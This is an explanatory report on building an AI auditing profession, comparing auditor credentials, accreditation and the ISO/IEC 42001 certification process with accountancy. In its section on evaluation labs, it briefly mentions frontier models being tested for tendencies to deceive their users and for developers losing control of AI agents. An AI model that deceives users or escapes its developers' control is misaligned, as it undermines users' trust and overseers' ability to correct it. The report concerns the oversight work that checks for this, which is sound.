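# Certified AI auditors and frontier evaluation labs as paths to an auditing profession

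## What an auditing profession requires and who is trying to build one

In an AI audit, an independent party examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Customers, regulators, investors and insurers want such audits because they have to rely on systems they cannot inspect, much as shareholders rely on accountants to check books they cannot go through themselves. Accountants built a profession around that service, with qualifying exams, a public register and penalties for bad work. AI auditing has only parts of one so far. Two groups are trying to supply the rest: auditors who used to check software for bias, privacy failures or weak IT controls, and research organisations that test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, for dangerous abilities.

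### Who checks whom

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being examined, in a scheme explained by ANSI, the American standards institute. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, using its own staff or consultants acting on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent body with no direct relationship to the customer or supplier, typically a regulator or a certification firm. One company's accounts can go through all three types: its internal audit department examines them, a bank considering a loan sends its own staff, and an outside audit firm signs an opinion that shareholders rely on.

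Writers on AI use the labels less consistently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on audits in the EU, applies "second-party" to contractors who sell audits to the company that developed the system, including the Big Four accountancy firms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a second party as someone with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, and counts bodies that issue certificates as third parties, according to the definition reproduced by ERA, the EU's railway agency. A firm paid by the developer is therefore a second party under the paper's definition but may be a third party under ISO's. The distinction matters because companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, so if the fee alone disqualifies an auditor, it disqualifies most of the accountancy profession too.

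An audit also differs from an evaluation, which measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network without help. An audit may use that measurement as part of its evidence, but it ends in a judgement, such as whether a developer kept its published promise to add safeguards before releasing a model with that ability.

Much of the work called auditing doesn't fit that description. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes three conditions from aerospace, where auditing is well established. Auditors must be external and independent, follow a traceable process under a standard, and gather evidence at the level where the fault would occur, so a claim about a whole system requires a test of the whole system. The paper's review screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept the 58 that looked beyond the model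 to the system around it. Almost two-thirds of those proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one.

### Certification, accreditation and registration

When an AI auditor advertises as "certified", it can be unclear who certified whom, because people use the word for four separate acts that accountancy keeps fairly distinct.

A body certifies a person by examining her and giving her a credential. An American who wants to become a certified public accountant (CPA) takes a 16-hour examination in four sections. She also needs about 2,000 hours of work verified by a licensed CPA, according to NASBA, the association of the state boards that license accountants. The credential is evidence only about her, and her employer may still run poor audits.

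Certifying an organisation works differently. ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. When the "system" is a company's policies and processes, the result is a management-system certificate. For AI, the standard for these certificates is ISO/IEC 42001. ISO writes the standards, and separate firms called certification bodies issue the certificates. The nearest equivalent in accountancy is the auditor's signed opinion on a company's accounts, though a management-system certificate covers procedures rather than figures.

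The certifier also has to be checked, which is done through accreditation, a higher body's formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) plays a comparable role for company audits in the UK. According to its *Supervision of Audit*, the FRC recognises four professional bodies that supervise auditors and five that award the audit qualification, reassesses them periodically, and can fine them or withdraw recognition. In most other fields accreditation is optional. ISO advises buyers that a certification body without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable, but buyers then have to work out for themselves which unaccredited bodies are.

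Registration, finally, is entry on an official list, and it matters most where the law bars anyone not on the list from doing the work. The audit that British company law requires is reserved in this way, and "registered auditor" is a protected title. According to the UK government's *Statutory Audit* entry in its list of regulated professions, people can register only if they belong to a recognised supervisory body and hold an appropriate audit qualification. The American system combines some of these steps, with a professional association providing the CPA examination and a state board issuing the licence. Registration gives the other approvals their force, because an accountant can keep selling audits after losing a voluntary credential but not after losing a compulsory registration.

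In AI, credentials for individuals appeared before there was an established way to vouch for their quality. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers AI assurance, which includes auditing and other ways of measuring and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. It found that the quality of existing certificates of competence was hard to establish, and that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. At the time, UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The government wanted to move towards professional certification or registration for individuals, but thought setting up a regulated industry body straight away might be premature.

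### Five tests of a profession

Certificates are easy to issue, but whether outsiders can rely on certified auditors depends on how competent and independent the auditors are, how comparable their results are, what happens to them after bad work, and whether there are enough of them.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an auditor needs both subject expertise and training and certification in audit procedure, like that which financial auditors receive. A machine-learning researcher may never have learned how to document evidence so that a second auditor can retrace it, and an experienced accountant may not notice that a test was too weak to reveal what a model can do. The same paper found little discussion of what AI auditors should know. The UK government, working with the Alan Turing Institute, found that assurance firms were training auditors in-house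 because the available courses were expensive or of little practical use. It also found that governance audits require more leadership and strategy skills, while technical audits require deeper knowledge of complex systems, so a single examination probably wouldn't suit all auditors.

Accountancy offers AI auditing a model, but also a warning about independence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors also depend on developers for access, because they can test only what the developer lets them reach. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) therefore call for three things: freedom to judge and publish without undue influence, the practical ability to run and repeat the tests, and institutions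 that last long enough to keep doing so. Their opening case illustrates the second condition. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for an international testing exercise in 2025 and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff are co-authors of the exercise's report. However, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. They acknowledge that Kenya might still have been able to repeat the evaluation alone, but being credited on a report is poor evidence of that ability.

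Audit results are comparable when two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach roughly the same conclusion, and when readers can compare one company's report with another's. Standard procedures should help. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which argues for training and accrediting AI auditors, cites a study of Belgium, where a shift towards more rule-based standards reduced errors in financial audits and increased auditors' independence. It is less clear how far this applies to AI, because rules help most when people already know what to look for. The UK government worried that certifying AI assurance processes now might imply a consensus that does not exist. Brundage and colleagues point out that in accountancy, a focus on procedure can lead auditors to miss systemic problems. They also describe an "expectations gap" in which the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules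 out fraud, while auditors claim much less. To be comparable, reports therefore have to state how much confidence they support as well as what the auditor concluded.

Financial auditors face real consequences. The July 2025 *News Releases* of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, include the permanent revocation of a Hong Kong firm's registration and a bar on its owner. The regulator finds such cases partly through inspections. Accounting Today reported that it inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed over 880 audits in 2025. Penalties of this kind require an inspector who can see the auditor's work and a registration that the auditor values. A voluntary association of AI auditors can investigate and expel a member, but the member's customers may never hear of it.

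Supply is the easiest test to state but perhaps also the easiest to misread, because a long list of registered auditors doesn't prove capacity. On 13 August 2026, the *Register of Statutory Auditors* of the UK's ICAEW listed 9,013 statutory auditors and 3,133 firms. The US regulator had 1,444 registered firms at the end of 2025, but by Accounting Today's figures, 863 of them, about three in five, did none of the audits that the registration is for. The UK government's estimate that AI assurance employs 12,500 people in Britain across more than 524 companies calls for the same caution, since third-party firms make up a relatively small part of that market.

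There are few frontier developers to audit, but few people have the skills to audit them. The audits must also be repeated more often than annual audits of accounts because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, changes to a model or its surrounding software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Stricter requirements, such as a harder examination or tighter rules on conflicts of interest, also reduce the number of available auditors, at least in the short run.

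### Where the two groups come from

The auditors who are building a conventional profession came to AI from work on bias, privacy and IT assurance. In late 2023 some of them founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Its leading members included Gemma Galdon-Clavell of Eticas and Shea Brown of BABL AI, whose firms both sell bias audits. Brown told IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, that audits inside companies are usually meant to protect the company, while his own field is concerned with whether an algorithm will harm people outside it. Galdon-Clavell described clients who had paid for software to find and reduce bias, but her team discovered that it did neither. Much larger interests have since entered the field, which *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes as driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting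 and venture capital. Auditors typically check a particular product, such as a hiring tool, for discrimination by race, gender or age, or for robustness, security and privacy. Alternatively, they compare a company's procedures for managing AI with a standard.

These auditors mainly lack a structure above them to set and enforce standards. The association's founders spoke of developing certification standards and, later, investigating members who broke them, whereas the FRC has statutory power to discipline the bodies that supervise auditors. In Britain, a consortium that the government promised in its 2025 roadmap is now under way, and BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads its work on professionalisation, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The basic tasks the government set for the consortium's first year include a voluntary code of ethics and an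 agreed account of the skills the job requires, and accountants have long had equivalents of both.

Evaluation labs are outside organisations that run technical tests on frontier models. They grew out of research on catastrophic risk, above all the worry that people might lose control of very capable AI systems. METR, one of the best known, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI gave the center early versions of GPT-4 to test for dangerous abilities, but the team could not train the model further for specific tasks, never had the version that OpenAI released, and worked under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that this was not an audit. METR is now a non-profit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research and Transluce are also evaluation labs. Third-party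 work on frontier models consists mainly of testing what a model can do and, increasingly, what it tends to do, such as deceive its users. Brundage and colleagues found that comparatively little of this work examines a developer's safety culture or risk governance.

These labs have expertise that a general auditor would struggle to match, but they have no common examination or register. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, with deep access to non-public information. They concluded that auditing of this kind did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They found that testing was voluntary, concentrated among a few developers, and usually done under confidential contracts that differed from case to case. Evaluators depended on developers'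 goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

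## Associations, training schemes and credentials for individual auditors

Proposals to accredit AI auditors predate most of the certificates now on sale. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who did AI audits or closely related work, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They concluded that claims about audits were hard to verify because there was no agreed definition of an audit. One of their six recommendations was to formalise the evaluation of auditors and, "potentially", their accreditation. They were firmer about requiring companies to undergo independent audits against clear standards. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), audits meant to show compliance still lacked defined norms and standardised practices.

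### An association and a declaration

According to IAPP, the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) grew out of meetings in Barcelona and Brussels, where policymakers encouraged a group of auditors to set up a formal body that the policymakers could consult. Civic Tech Field Guide's *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)* (2024) dates the founding to 2024 rather than late 2023, and lists researchers such as Rumman Chowdhury and Jacob Metcalf among the founders. The association planned to focus on third-party auditors but also to help freelancers and in-house auditors.

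The association's most tangible product so far is an Audit Body of Knowledge, written by its certification working group under Patrick Sullivan, a vice-president of the audit firm A-LIGN. A body of knowledge is an agreed account of what members of a profession should know, and an association needs one before it can set a sensible exam. The work is useful, but it's an early step, and the four credentials examined below all come from other organisations.

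The working group also took part in workshops in Seville on 26 and 27 June 2025, and the participants signed a declaration the following month. According to A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), they found that the field had no consistent terminology, no professional standards, no agreed methods or metrics, and little agreement on what qualifications an auditor needs. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini had made much the same complaints three years earlier.

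The participants made six commitments. They would develop a credible, interdisciplinary profession, align its practice with recognised regulations and standards, and define the competencies and ethical principles of an auditor. They would also offer their experience to developers and policymakers, cooperate across countries, and give affected communities a real part in audits, from choosing the scope to following up on the results. Their first task was to define and test a "minimum viable audit" for different uses of AI. They set no deadline and specified no penalty for signatories who ignore the commitments.

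The published text doesn't name the signatories. It describes them as experts from regulation, law, ethics, engineering, standards development and audit practice, so a reader can't tell how many sell audits. That matters because the declaration singles out ISO/IEC 42001 and its information-security counterpart, ISO/IEC 27001, along with the two standards for the firms that certify companies against them. A-LIGN audits companies against such standards and gains if they become the core of the new profession. Its interest doesn't make the commitments bad. Common standards would make audits easier to compare, and consulting affected communities would, if anything, make audits slower and more expensive to provide.

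### ForHumanity's copy of financial auditing

ForHumanity, an American non-profit founded in 2016, started earlier and has built much more of the infrastructure for a profession. It drafts audit criteria with the help of contributors, whose number grew from more than 1,500 in its 2023 manual to more than 3,100 by January 2026, according to ForHumanity's *AEDT Certification Use Case Definitions* (2026). These figures do not show how many contributors are qualified auditors.

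ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) sets out a system modelled on the audit of company accounts. ForHumanity turns a law, such as the EU's data protection regulation, into a list of criteria that a company either meets or doesn't, and asks the regulator to approve the list. It then licenses the criteria to certification bodies, which must employ people whom ForHumanity has trained and examined. National accreditation services check the certification bodies. Consultants can use the same criteria to help a company prepare for an audit, but may not then audit that company. The certification body is liable if it falsely declares that a company complies.

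The pass-or-fail criteria leave companies some discretion. A company must satisfy every criterion that contains "shall", but it can satisfy one that contains "should" by documenting why it accepted the risk instead. Two companies could therefore treat the same risk quite differently and both pass. This flexibility is reasonable in rules that cover many kinds of AI system, but it means the auditor often checks whether a company made a decision properly rather than whether the decision was right.

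The system also relies heavily on ForHumanity, which writes the criteria, trains and examines the auditors, licenses the firms and keeps the register of certified people. British accountancy divides comparable jobs among several bodies supervised by the FRC. The manual gives accreditation services and governments a supervisory role, but ForHumanity can't make them accept it.

### How to earn four of the credentials

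The four credentials differ most in where they put the main hurdle. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, puts it before the exam. Its Advanced in AI Audit credential (AAIA), introduced in 2025, is open only to people who already hold another qualification. ISACA accepts holders of its own Certified Information Systems Auditor credential, as well as qualified accountants and internal auditors whose work focuses on IT audit or IT advice. It has since added more accounting qualifications, first the Canadian, Australian and Japanese ones announced in its *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*, and later others from England, Nigeria and Hong Kong. The AAIA requires little further work experience because ISACA relies on the earlier qualification to show that the candidate can audit.

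The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. Candidates take it at a test centre or, in most countries, at home under remote supervision. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a training company, AI operations make up 46% of the exam and AI governance and risk 33%. The operations part ranges from data management and algorithm development to security threats and incident response. The remaining 21% covers tools and techniques, which ISACA describes mainly as the ability to use AI to plan audits, sample evidence and write reports, so this part is mostly about auditing with AI rather than auditing AI systems.

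The pass mark is 450 on a scale that ends at 800, which doesn't translate directly into a share of correct answers. Training companies list different prices. Training Camp's *What Is AAIA* gives $459 for ISACA members and $599 for others, while Open Exam Prep gives $575 and $760. ISACA charges another $50 to process the application. Holders renew every three years with 30 hours of further education, without retaking the exam. They must also follow ISACA's *Code of Professional Ethics*, which requires objectivity and professional care, and ISACA can revoke the certification of anyone who cheats in an exam. ISACA reports more than 185,000 members, but its account of the AAIA doesn't say how many people hold the certification.

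PECB, a company that certifies individuals in many fields, lets anyone take the exam for its ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor credential, with or without a course, but requires experience for the credential itself. According to NobleProg, which resells the course, it consists of four days' teaching with the exam on the fifth. A candidate who passes but has no experience can become only a "Provisional Auditor". To become a Lead Auditor, a candidate needs five years' professional experience, two of them in AI management, and 300 hours of audit work, confirmed by two referees. Senior Lead Auditor, the next grade, requires ten years' experience, seven of them in AI management, and 1,000 hours of audit work.

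PECB's two descriptions of the 300-hour requirement differ in strictness. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* refers to audits of management systems in general, whereas *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor*, the entry for PECB's digital badge, specifies audits of AI management systems. An experienced information security auditor might therefore meet the first requirement but not the second. Under both descriptions, internal and independent audits count towards the total.

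The scheme divides the exam's 80 questions among seven subjects. Twelve are on the basics of AI and AI management, and eight are on the standard's requirements. The other sixty are on auditing: its principles, how to prepare, conduct and close an audit, and how to manage a programme of audits. The pass mark is 70%, or 56 correct answers, with no separate minimum for each subject. In theory, a candidate could pass with 75% by answering only the auditing questions correctly, though this is unlikely.

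According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook*, the exam lasts three hours and is open-book, so candidates may bring the standard, the course materials and their own notes. Each question has three possible answers, so someone who knew 44 of the 80 and guessed the rest would, on average, just reach the pass mark. Candidates can retake the exam as often as they like, but they have to wait 15 days after a first failure.

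Without a course, the exam costs $1,000 and the application for certification $500, and holders pay $120 a year after the first year. A Lead Auditor must report 90 hours of professional activity over three years, which can include private study and conferences. PECB has the most detailed disciplinary rules of the four. It can suspend a holder while it investigates serious complaints, and it can revoke the credential for a breach of its code of ethics, subject to appeal. The scheme and handbook don't give the number of holders.

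IEEE, the engineers' association, requires much less experience. Its CertifAIEd Professional Certification requires one year of using AI at work, and IEEE recommends it to human resources staff, insurance underwriters, lawyers and legislators as well as people who build AI systems. The syllabus covers accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias, and a method for assessing products against IEEE's criteria for each. After IEEE verifies their work experience, applicants must complete training and take an exam. IEEE's description doesn't specify the exam's format. The total cost with the self-study course is $1,198 for members and $1,448 for others. The certification lasts three years.

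IEEE publishes a register, so its credential is the only one of the four whose number of holders an outsider can easily estimate. The register has about 240 entries, including a few duplicates. Only around 20 are marked with one of the additional grades, which include Lead Assessor and Licensed Assessor. If those grades are the better guide to who is ready to lead an assessment, few people are. Outsiders can check whether a particular person is listed, but IEEE's description of the programme covers only renewal, not how someone could lose the certification for bad work.

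ForHumanity has almost no entry requirements. Its Canadian branch says that anyone can take free training and then a certification exam, although ForHumanity charges for the certification itself. Students take a compulsory foundation course and then choose from subjects that now include the EU AI Act, India's data protection law and New York's rules on automated hiring tools. The 2023 manual requires students to score at least 70% on the lecture quizzes and then take a supervised, closed-book exam. It requires no degree or apprenticeship, though it suggests that both might come later.

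A ForHumanity Certified Auditor must keep up with changes in the law and accept ForHumanity's *Code of Ethics*. She can't issue certificates under the scheme on her own, because only a licensed certification body can. ForHumanity promises a searchable register in its manual, but neither the manual nor the course list gives the number of certified auditors. At least one firm, BABL AI, has used the credential. Its *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* reports that the company's auditors are ForHumanity-certified for New York bias audits and also follow the US audit regulator's standard on evidence.

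### Who checks the bodies that certify people

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify individuals. It governs how they work out what a job requires, set a fair exam, make impartial decisions, handle appeals, and renew or withdraw certificates, but it doesn't specify what an AI auditor should know. An accreditation service can assess a certifier against the standard.

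PECB wrote its scheme to follow this standard. A panel analysed the tasks and skills of the job, partly using survey results, and the analysis led to the exam's seven subjects. An advisory board reviews the scheme. This is evidence that PECB runs the exam carefully and that the questions match the syllabus. It's much weaker evidence that the syllabus covers everything a customer would expect an AI auditor to know, because the certifier decides which job it is certifying people for, and PECB chose auditing a management system.

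The standard also treats training and certifying the same people as a threat to impartiality, since a certifier might be more lenient with candidates who bought its course. A certifier can't require its own training where an equivalent exists. PECB meets this condition by letting people take the exam without a course. IEEE makes candidates pay for exam preparation as well as the exam, and ForHumanity requires them to complete its own foundation course. Either might have to change its rules, or show that no equivalent exists, before it could be accredited.

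Of the four, PECB has the clearest evidence of accreditation. Its handbook lists ISO/IEC 17024 accreditations from the International Accreditation Service in the US, UKAS in Britain and the Korean Accreditation Board, while its badge entry lists a French body instead of the Korean one. The UKAS accreditation is hard to reconcile with the UK government's 2025 finding that no existing certificate of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The government may have missed PECB or had other certificates in mind. Accreditation also covers only specified schemes, so a certifier can be accredited for its information-security credentials but not for a newer one on AI. PECB's two lists describe the organisation's accreditations, not the schemes they cover, so a careful buyer would ask the accreditation body whether the AI scheme is included.

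The AAIA's accreditation status is also uncertain. O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, lists the credential as ANSI-accredited but doesn't name the standard. IEEE claims no accreditation in its description of CertifAIEd. In its manual, ForHumanity expects government-approved accreditation services to review how it certifies individuals, but this is the system it wants to see, not an approval it already holds.

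### What the syllabuses ask candidates to do

An auditor judging whether an AI system is safe or fair will often depend on a test of the model, so it matters whether any of the four credentials requires candidates to design such a test, run one or find faults in someone else's.

| Credential | Main subjects | How candidates are examined | Nearest thing to a model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA (ISACA) | AI governance and risk, AI operations, use of AI in audits | 90 multiple-choice questions | Knowledge of testing techniques for AI systems |
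| ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor (PECB) | Basics of AI, the standard, the audit process | 80 multiple-choice questions, open-book | Audit test plans, and "technical verification" as a way to collect evidence |
| CertifAIEd (IEEE) | Accountability, transparency, privacy, algorithmic bias | Exam, format not given | Use of IEEE's criteria for algorithmic bias |
| Certified Auditor (ForHumanity) | Foundations of AI auditing, then the criteria for a chosen law | Quizzes and a closed-book exam | Bias criteria, in some courses |

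None of the published syllabuses requires a candidate to do any of the three. The AAIA comes closest because its syllabus includes testing techniques. A multiple-choice question can ask what is wrong with a flawed test, but picking the flaw from a short list is easier than noticing it unprompted in a long technical report. Suppose a company has tested its hiring software for age discrimination. A newly certified auditor would probably know to ask for the results, check who approved them and keep a record of what she saw. If the test included too few applicants over fifty to reveal a difference, whether she noticed would depend mostly on what she had learned elsewhere.

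PECB's sample exam questions describe an audit team's first visit to an AI company. The team finds that some documents lack version numbers and approval dates, observes the use of personal protective equipment, and reports its conclusions orally. The candidate has to say whether the visit took place at the correct location, how serious the missing details would be if the company didn't fix them, and whether the team should have put its conclusions in writing. One question does concern the technology. The team hadn't thoroughly assessed the company's technical infrastructure, so it may not have been ready to plan the rest of the audit. With small changes, the scenario could be about almost any company. The five sample questions may not represent the whole exam, but their mix of topics is consistent with the syllabus.

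In PECB's defence, its syllabus covers the role of technical experts on an audit team, and certification bodies must meet separate rules on their teams' collective knowledge. A good lead auditor could bring in a statistician to examine the hiring test, but she would still have to realise that she needed one and decide how far the statistician's doubts should affect the conclusion.

### What broad credentials are good for

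The best argument for these credentials is that much of auditing is the same across subjects. An auditor of either accounts or AI has to choose a sample, corroborate what people tell her and turn down work when she has a conflict of interest. Even BABL AI, which sells a rival credential on the grounds that algorithm auditors need additional abilities, accepts part of this. Its *AI & Algorithm Audit Certification Handbook 2024* (2024) calls existing audit standards critically important for independence and professional conduct, but argues that auditors also need to understand a fast-changing technology and how it affects society.

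Codes of ethics are another advantage of these credentials, if the issuer enforces them. A PECB auditor can lose her certificate after bad work, although she can keep selling audits without it, as with any voluntary credential.

Broad credentials can also add auditors quickly. ISACA can recruit accountants and IT auditors who already know how to audit, and ForHumanity can teach people online in any country. A scheme that required two years of machine learning research experience would produce far fewer auditors. That requirement would also be excessive for checking whether a bank has an inventory of its AI systems and someone responsible for each.

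Critics say these credentials mostly certify vocabulary, and the market for ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors partly supports that criticism. Several companies sell certificates with nearly the same title on very different terms. CertiProf's *ISO 42001 Lead Auditor Certification* costs $150 and includes one exam attempt. TRECCERT's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* costs €519 and requires experience, part of which a degree can replace. GSDC's *Certified ISO 42001 Lead Auditor* has a 40-mark multiple-choice exam with a pass mark of 26 and a free second attempt. PECB charges $1,500 to candidates who don't take a course and also requires 300 hours of audits.

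A customer who sees "ISO 42001 Lead Auditor" on a CV can't tell from the title which of these the holder completed. If employers treat the certificates as interchangeable, candidates have good reason to choose the cheapest and easiest, and an issuer that makes its exam harder may lose business. The British assurance firms that train their auditors in-house may already give such certificates less weight.

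The charge is fair for a certificate that someone can earn in a week with no experience, which is why PECB's distinction between a Provisional Auditor and a Lead Auditor matters more than anything in its exam. It is less fair for the AAIA, because everyone who holds one has already qualified as an auditor or accountant. An experienced auditor with one of the stricter credentials is probably a sensible choice for work on management procedures. But none of the four credentials shows that the holder can tell a good test of a frontier model's capabilities from a bad one, and proposals for a separate frontier credential are meant to fill that gap.

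## How an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is awarded and what it shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, unlike lead auditor credentials, covers an organisation's AI management system. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, an individual can hold one only as a sole trader who operates such a system.

Suppose a developer with 200 employees applies for a certificate. It trains its own language models, sells access to them and uses them to answer its own customers' questions. A real developer would face the same rules.

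### What the developer has to put in place

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023. It is meant for organisations that provide or use AI-based products and services, according to OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026). The same standard therefore applies to a hospital that buys an AI scheduling tool and a company that trains frontier models.

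The developer first chooses the scope, which is the part of the organisation and the AI systems that the certificate will cover. AIQI Consortium accepts that this can be a single department, but the certification body must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the developer certifies only the team that sells access to its models, that team's risk assessment must still address the computers and services that other departments run for it.

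The developer then carries out two assessments, which *How Long Does ISO 42001 Take*, a guide from the vendor ISMS.online, distinguishes by who might suffer. The risk assessment looks for anything that could stop the developer from meeting the objectives it has set for its management system, such as a lack of weekend monitoring that might make it miss its target for responding to incidents. The impact assessment considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society, such as the chance that a user follows a model's bad medical advice. ISMS.online finds that new programmes spend the most time on this phase, because some of the concepts are new even to teams with experience of information security.

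Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, or safeguards, in nine areas, including data management, the life cycle of AI systems, responsible use and relations with other companies. In a document called the statement of applicability, the developer records which controls it will apply and why it has left out the rest. The auditors later work from this document. Each control that applies needs a person responsible for it and evidence that it works.

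Most of these controls require a process rather than a result. For example, the developer has to plan how it will test its models, but ISO doesn't set a score the models must reach. For some technical questions, there are hardly any established requirements that ISO could adopt. AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully covers keeping a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it.

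Finally, the developer has to check itself. The outline in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* includes monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action. AIQI Consortium thinks that a new organisation might qualify before it is fully operational if it can show that suitable policies and procedures are in place. This helps start-ups, but a certificate awarded that early mostly shows what the company intends to do.

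### Two visits and a decision

Before the audit, the certification body works out how many days it needs and whether it has suitable people. It also asks which information the developer can't show the audit team, since source code, raw data and records of how safeguards work may all be confidential. The rules appear in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's national accreditation board for certification bodies. They require the certification body to decide whether it can audit adequately without the missing information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the developer grants access. The certification body can therefore insist on access, although the developer is paying it for the audit.

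LRQA, a certification body, describes the two visits in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. The first, called stage 1, usually lasts two days. The auditor reads the developer's AI policy, risk assessment, statement of applicability and records of internal audits, and asks senior managers how the system fits their plans for the business. She checks whether the system is documented and ready for a full audit, and plans the second visit. LRQA confirms the second visit only after someone else has reviewed the results of the first.

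In stage 2, the auditors find out whether people follow the system. They interview staff, observe work and read records, but they have time to check only a sample. Suppose the developer made 12 releases in the past year, and its procedure requires the head of safety to sign an impact assessment before each one. The auditors might pick three releases, ask for the signed assessments, compare their dates with the release dates, and ask an engineer what happened when an assessment showed a problem.

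This kind of sampling detects frequent lapses more reliably than rare ones. If the developer skipped the assessment for two of the 12 releases, an auditor who picked three at random would miss both about 55% of the time. If it skipped eight, she would miss them all less than 2% of the time. LRQA warns its customers that a clean result in one area doesn't necessarily mean there are no problems there, and the rules require auditors to state this uncertainty at the closing meeting and in their report.

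When auditors find that the developer hasn't met a requirement, they record a nonconformity and grade it. LRQA treats it as major if part of the system is missing or has failed, or if the evidence raises significant doubt that the company can meet its own policy, its public commitments or the regulations that apply to it. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that hasn't yet had a significant effect. One late signature would probably be minor, while a year of releases without any assessments would be major. The developer has to work out the cause and the remedy itself. The auditors may not suggest either, because they would then be advising the company they are supposed to judge.

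People at the certification body other than the auditors read the audit report and decide whether to award the certificate. This separation protects against an auditor who has become too friendly with the developer's staff, but the people deciding can't consider evidence that the auditor never collected. Before awarding the certificate, they need proof that the developer has corrected any major nonconformity and an acceptable plan for correcting any minor one. If the certification body can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2.

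### Three years of follow-up

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body must make a surveillance visit at least once each calendar year until the renewal audit, with the first within 12 months of the certification decision. LRQA normally visits every six months. The auditors check what the developer did about earlier nonconformities, how it handles complaints, what has changed, and whether it still carries out internal audits. They don't have to re-examine the whole system until the renewal audit in the third year, and the developer must then correct any major nonconformities before the old certificate expires.

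Serious problems between renewals can cost the developer its certificate. The certification body can audit at short notice, for instance to investigate a complaint. LRQA follows up a major nonconformity from a surveillance visit with a special visit, normally within three months, and treats this as the first step towards suspension. A certification body must suspend a certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow the required visits. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months, after which the certification body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope.

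The timetable suits a factory better than an AI developer, whose models may change several times between visits. The developer must report major changes to its management system and processes without delay, but the general rules don't list the release of a more capable model as an example. If the developer trains the new model under the same procedures, it may reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. The AI-specific rules do require surveillance to take account of risks from the client's AI systems, and an attentive auditor would ask about the new model at the next visit, but it may have been in use for months by then.

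### Who checks the certification body

An accreditation body checks the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of all management systems, including quality and environmental ones. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifying AI management systems (ISO, 2025). ANAB, the American accreditation board, lists 42006 among its accreditation requirements (ANAB, *ISO/IEC 42001*).

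NABCB's check begins with a checklist. Next to each requirement, the certification body writes which of its own documents addresses it, and NABCB's assessors mark "yes" or "no" and add comments. A certification body with well-written manuals but careless auditors could pass such a review, so it matters that accreditation staff can also watch an audit at a client's premises.

NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) does not divide the board's AI accreditation by sector, so a certification body that has audited only retailers' chatbots can use the same accreditation to audit a frontier developer. The body must make sure for each audit that its team understands the client's technology, but its accreditation isn't evidence that it has done so for frontier models.

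Accreditation bodies recognise one another through an arrangement run by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). IAF (2023) counted 75 accreditation bodies in the arrangement for management systems. They had accredited more than 2,000 certification bodies, which had issued an estimated two million certificates across all standards. Customers can use the forum's database, CertSearch, to check that a certificate is valid and that the certification body that issued it is accredited for that standard.

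### What ISO/IEC 42006 added

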